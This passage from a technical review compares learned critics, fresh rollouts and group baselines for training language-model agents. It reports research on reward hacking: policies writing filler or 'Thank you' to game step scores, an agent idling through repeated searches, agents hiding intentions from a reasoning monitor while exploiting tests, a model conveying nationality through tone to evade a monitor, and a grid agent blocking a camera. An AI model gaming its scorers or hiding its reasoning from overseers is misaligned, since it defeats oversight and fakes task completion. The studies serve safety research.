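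| Test | Base model, critic only | Base model, mixed values | Fine-tuned, critic only | Fine-tuned, mixed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 on a smaller grid | 202.7 | 239.8 | 487.3 | 465.0 |
| 2048 with different tiles | 1,912.9 | 2,229.1 | 6,248.7 | 5,818.1 |
| Sokoban, new levels | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Sokoban, changed actions | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sokoban, changed symbols | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

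The random games helped on every test when training began from the base model. After fine-tuning, the learned critic alone did better on both versions of 2048. Perhaps a random player's results become a worse guide as the policy improves, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

More random games did not always help. In 2048, a version of the method without a learned critic needed at least 100 games per position, and with 10 it did worse than with none. In Sokoban, 10 games worked better than 100 or 1,000. Yu and colleagues argue that a random player rarely solves a level, so averaging over many games dilutes the few successes and makes all moves look alike. But averaging over more games measures the expected difference between two moves more precisely without shrinking it. Alternatively, the random player's values may rank some moves wrongly, and more games may make training follow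 that ranking more closely.

This shortcut needs a fast simulator and a task where random play is informative. An agent that clicked at random would almost never open the right invoice, so nearly every page would get a value of zero.

### Comparisons at equal cost

VinePPO compared fresh continuations with a critic at equal running time, but only on short maths solutions. Guo and colleagues compared continuations with GRPO at equal running time, also in maths.

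Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO, counting the compute used to train the critic. In their language-model experiments, the critic was worth training at small compute budgets, but at large ones GRPO matched PPO with less compute. This fits their earlier result that larger batches help GRPO overcome its noise. They used only one starting model in each language-model setting, so the crossover point could differ for other models.

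Shan and colleagues found a similar pattern in maths when they changed only the advantage estimates and kept the policy's update rule the same. An ordinary critic, trained in advance, gave an early lead over methods that use group averages, but most of that lead had gone by the end. Their reasoning critic's lead kept growing, but it needs much more compute per step.

None of these studies compares fresh continuations from the current policy with a learned critic at equal compute on a multi-turn agent task. GiGPO's comparison with PPO comes closest in its tasks, but it uses no fresh continuations and does not equalise compute.

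### Which conditions decide the choice?

| Condition | Fresh continuations | Grouping by state | Learned critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment can return to a mid-task state | Essential | Not needed | Not needed |
| The agent can repeat the task from the same start | Not needed if mid-task states can be restored | Essential | Not needed |
| Different attempts pass through the same states | Not needed | Essential | Helpful |
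| Finishing an attempt is slow | Multiplies the cost | No extra cost beyond the group | No extra attempts |
| Many tasks resemble one another | Little benefit | Little benefit | Large benefit |

**Irreversible actions** make both extra rollouts and group comparisons risky. Eight continuations from a payment page could pay the supplier eight times, and so could eight full attempts at the task. A copy of the site with fake payments solves this if its full state can be restored. Without such a copy, a critic can still learn from one attempt per task. *Le Critique* lists this as an advantage of value functions, since they provide token-level credit without groups.

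Whether a critic or extra rollouts work better can depend on how much the tasks have in common. Guo and colleagues argue that each maths problem is like a separate environment, so eight attempts per problem give a critic too little data. A critic has more to learn from when an agent does thousands of tasks on the same few websites. It can learn once that the old account's page is a dead end and apply this to every later task, while Monte Carlo estimates need new rollouts to establish it each time.

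Extra rollouts can also be combined with a learned critic. *FOCUS* (2026), a method for long agent tasks, runs a fixed number of continuations and chooses which states to run them from. It combines the results with the critic's prediction, which counts as a set number of imaginary continuations. If that number were four, a prediction of 0.6 and four real failures would give a value of 0.3. The critic then trains on the values from the continuations, which can also improve its predictions for similar states in later tasks.

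## What happens when the policy learns to exploit the value estimate?

Training pushes the policy towards behaviour that the scorer overrates, so a scorer that is accurate on ordinary attempts can still ruin a training run. A critic that keeps learning from fresh outcomes can correct such errors after a delay, while a frozen scorer keeps rewarding the same behaviour. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum delayed the collapse of training, and withholding step rewards until the agent submits some work prevented a collapse. Neither change helps if the policy can pass the outcome check without completing the task, and even an accurate critic then credits the steps that led to the false pass.

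### Why average accuracy offers no protection

A scorer makes an ordinary error when it misjudges something the policy would have done anyway. The policy exploits that error when training makes the behaviour more common because it scores well.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that always fails but gets a score of 1. The scorer correctly predicts a 0.4 chance of success for every other attempt, so its average error is only 0.001. Training uses the score as the reward and subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective gives each attempt $y$ a probability proportional to

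$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{\text{score}(y)/\beta}$$

| Penalty weight β | Attempts that use the trick (%) | Average score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 99.4 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The scorer is the same in every row, but its average error is above 0.99 in the last row. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a general pattern in which strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. They add that penalising the policy for drifting doesn't reliably prevent this, because a trick such as a flattering tone may need only a small change in the text.

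This danger arises when training bootstraps from the score or uses it as a reward, not when the score is just a baseline.

### Frozen and refitted scorers

Exploitation produces the data needed to correct the scorer, but only a scorer that is still training can learn from that data. In the old-account example, the critic predicts 0.6 for a dead end, so bootstrapping at first makes the policy log in to that account more often. Suppose each round of training closes a tenth of the gap between the prediction and the true value of 0, while the starting value stays at 0.4. The credit for logging in there then turns negative after four rounds. A frozen progress model would keep predicting 0.6 no matter how long the policy trained.

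The delay can do lasting damage. By the time the critic corrects its prediction, the policy may rarely choose the right account, which leaves few successes to learn from. The policy may also have found another page that the critic overrates.

Refitting works only if the new labels contain information that the scorer lacks. MiRA's progress model learns from a language model's sub-goal checks, so more training on those checks cannot remove errors the checks share. Similarly, the survey by Wang and colleagues reports that retraining reward models during reinforcement learning reduced exploitation only with particular choices about how to update the model and which data to carry over. Without outside evidence, such as human judgements, the policy and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots.

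### Three ways to exploit step scores

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) documented how policies exploit a frozen process reward model. They trained the model on human labels of whether each step in a maths solution was correct. It did well on the usual tests, with the highest average score on a benchmark for finding the first wrong step (57.5, compared with the previous best of 56.5). When it was used to choose among 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, it picked a correct one 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for a majority vote.

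Yet when Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to maximise the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30 per cent, well below the untrained model's 39.5. The selection test had not revealed this problem because choosing among existing answers searches far less widely than training does.

They saw three kinds of failure across their experiments:

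| What the policy learned to write | Why it scored well |
|---|---|
| A plan with no solution | Planning steps scored higher than attempts to solve the problem |
| One enormous step | The baseline penalised responses with more steps |
| "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing | The scorer could not see that no solution would follow |

In one example of the first failure, the response lists seven steps for evaluating a trigonometric sum but never calculates anything. Adding the scores encourages this because each well-rated planning step raises the total.

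The second failure came from subtracting the group's average step score from every step. Suppose two responses each have a total score of 0.3 and the average is 0.05 per step. A response with two steps is left with +0.2, while one with ten steps is left with −0.2. The code split steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by averaging over tokens and dividing by the maximum response length.

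The third failure comes from how the scorer evaluates a response. It processes the question and the steps so far, and a polite remark contains no mathematical error for it to penalize. Changing how training combines the scores doesn't solve this.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

PURE, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, judges a response by its worst step. If the worst step is number $w$, the return from step $t$ is

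$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $n$ is the number of steps. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, then adds the results as usual.

The scores below are invented. A filler step restates the problem or announces a plan.

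| Response | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Five filler steps at +0.3, then a wrong step at −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Five filler steps only | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Ten filler steps only | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Correct solution with steps at 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| "Thank you", scored 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

In the first response, summing the rewards gives the six steps returns of +0.5, +0.2, −0.1, −0.4, −0.7 and −1. Before any baseline is subtracted, training therefore encourages the first two filler steps and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. Taking the minimum instead gives all six steps a return of −1.

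Taking the minimum step score removes the reward for adding filler, since ten filler steps score no higher than five filler steps. But it also makes every extra step a risk, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. In the table, "Thank you" scores higher than the correct solution. This fits what happened in training. The minimum kept training stable for more than 200 training steps, but at training step 270 the policy's accuracy dropped sharply while its step scores rose, and its responses became empty or irrelevant. Cheng and colleagues saw this collapse in every run that used step scores alone.

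PURE also can't reward a recovery. In the four-segment attempt from the section on units of credit, segment 2 contained a serious mistake and segment 3 repaired it. If segment 2 has the lowest score, −1, PURE gives segments 1 and 2 a return of −1 and segments 3 and 4 a return of 0. An attempt that never repaired the mistake could get the same returns. A critic that accurately predicted the chance of success would give segment 3 +0.4 for the repair.

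### What a few verified answers added

Cheng and colleagues also combined the minimum with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, but gave this reward on only a tenth of the 8,000 training problems. The table shows average percentage scores on five maths benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Step scores, using the minimum | 40.3 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
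| Verified answers on all problems | 40.6 | 43.8 | 48.3 |
| Step scores, plus verified answers on a tenth | 43.3 | 47.6 | 53.3 |

(The paper prints 49.3 for step scores with the last model, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3.)

The combination did best with all three models, and runs with step scores matched the accuracy of runs with verified answers alone in about 30 per cent as many training steps. The verified answers also kept training stable, probably because a reply of "Thank you" never earns the reward for a correct answer.

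Almost all of the last model's five-point gain came from one benchmark, where its score rose from 60.0 to 82.5 per cent, or nine more correct answers out of 40. The other two models' gains of two to three points are therefore probably a better guide. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out the later collapse of the runs that used step scores alone.

### Withholding step rewards

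A policy can exploit step rewards even when every check behind them is accurate. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. A program awarded up to 0.4 per turn for correct formatting, a working tool call and a useful choice of tool. The outcome reward was 10 for a patch that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed them, −1 for submitting an empty patch and −2 for not submitting.

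When training added these rewards together, five extra turns could earn 2 points and cancel the penalty for never submitting. The policy learned to repeat the same text search until it reached the turn limit. Its total reward rose throughout training while the outcome reward fell. As with the partial-progress scores that favoured policy B over policy A, the total was the wrong objective even though the checks were right. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies failures like this, which arise from how training combines several rewards.

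Sun and colleagues address this with a gate that counts the step rewards only if the agent submits a non-empty patch. The next table gives results as percentages of attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

| Training | Submitted | Submitted after changing the code | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47.6 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| Rewards added, 100 steps | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
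| Gated rewards, 75 steps | 93.8 | 22.4 | 0.2 |
| Gated rewards, 100 steps | 80.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 |

The gate prevented the collapse, but it didn't teach the model to fix bugs. The share of attempts that submitted an empty patch (the first column minus the second) rose from 28 per cent after fine-tuning to 71 per cent after 75 steps with the gate. An empty patch earns no step rewards, so most of the increase in submissions must come from the outcome reward, which is one point higher for an empty patch than for no submission. On a second set of 50 tasks, submissions rose from 22 to 86 per cent and code changes from 12 to 42 per cent, but the model solved none of the tasks.

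The step rewards had some effect. When Sun and colleagues opened the gate only for patches that passed the tests, the model almost never received a step reward, and its rates of submitting and changing code improved more slowly than when any submission opened the gate. With no gate, both rates had fallen to zero after 75 steps. The best threshold therefore seems to be an outcome that the model can reach often, but not by idling. Such a gate would still open for a patch that changes one irrelevant line.

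### Language models as judges

A language model that scores intermediate steps can recognise filler or an irrelevant reply, but it has its own weaknesses. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes attacks in which text inserted into an answer made a judge model give the attacker's target verdict. The attackers were separate optimisation programs, so the experiments show that this weakness exists, but not that a policy would find it during training.

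In a study of coding agents that the survey reviews, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning caught more reward hacking than one that saw only their actions. When training also penalised what the monitor caught, the agents learned to keep their intentions out of the written reasoning and continued to exploit the tests. Combining several judges helps only partly because, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* notes, the judges share systematic errors.

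Learning to exploit a score can also change how a model behaves in other settings. Wang and colleagues review another study in which models that had learned to hack coding tasks during reinforcement learning later cooperated with malicious goals and took actions resembling sabotage outside those tasks.

### Errors in the outcome check

Refitting a critic to outcomes corrects its errors in predicting the outcome check, but not errors in the check itself. Suppose the script in the invoice task looks for the newest invoice's number anywhere on the final page. The list of invoices also shows that number, so an agent that stops at the list passes. A well-trained critic will then predict 1 for the list page, even though the agent hasn't opened the invoice. Fresh continuations from that page also pass, so the critic would appear perfectly accurate on the test from earlier sections.

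In one PURE experiment that combined verified answers with step scores at double weight, the verifier began to accept some very long, repetitive responses as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried using a program that measured repetition to withhold the correct-answer reward from such responses. This hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the program missed.

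### Credit for steps that nobody understands

The more steps a value estimate assigns credit over, the more easily it can reward a harmless-looking step for a trick that comes much later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, which is an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. This can happen even when the critic is accurate, because if the trick works, the value does rise after the step that prepares it.

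Their method, from Google DeepMind, is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^{\text{immediate}}(s,a)+r^{\text{approval}}(s,a)\big]$$

The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule, but must judge each step without seeing its actual consequences. Rewards from later steps don't count toward earlier ones. The policy can still learn a long plan, provided the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

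Rewarding each step with an overseer's approval differs from setting λ to 0 in GAE, although both give credit for one step at a time. The overseer bases approval on a forecast, while a critic learns to predict the next state's value from later outcomes, including any that the policy obtained by a trick.

### MONA's experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three small tasks, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first two tasks, which had two steps each, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

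In the first task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which was scored by the proportion of those tests it passed. A judge model rewarded the tests for being correct but not for covering the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

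In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model evaded the monitor by conveying nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Swapping the nationalities greatly reduced its score. The swap made no difference to the model trained with MONA, whose score stayed near the best possible without using nationality.

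The third task was a grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Agents trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera, while those trained one step at a time with accurate approval did not. With noise added to the approval, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

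In another experiment on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the outcome when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the tone influenced the frozen copy too. This approval signal is a Monte Carlo value estimate under a frozen policy. More accurate continuations would not have helped, because the estimate already measured the reward that the trick obtained.

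### What MONA costs

MONA gives up any good strategy that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake and later judged brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. For this reason, and because they consider the risks from current systems limited, they don't generally recommend MONA for today's models. They advise better monitoring first, and suggest MONA only for special cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

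The method also doesn't prevent tricks that fit in a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making a step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Logging in might be a small enough subtask, since a person can check which account is open, but a subtask that takes 50 turns is probably too large.

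Giving approval also takes overseers' time, so designers would like to train a model to do it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid world. The first two rows come from MONA's published data, and the third is Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

| Training | Blocked the camera (%) | Did the intended task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 7.7 |
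| MONA with exact approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The learned overseer consisted of two simple classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and the other predicting the trick, and its approval was the difference between their predictions. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at almost everything rarely gets the chance to block a camera. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Longer training could make the agent better at the task or teach it to exploit the classifiers.
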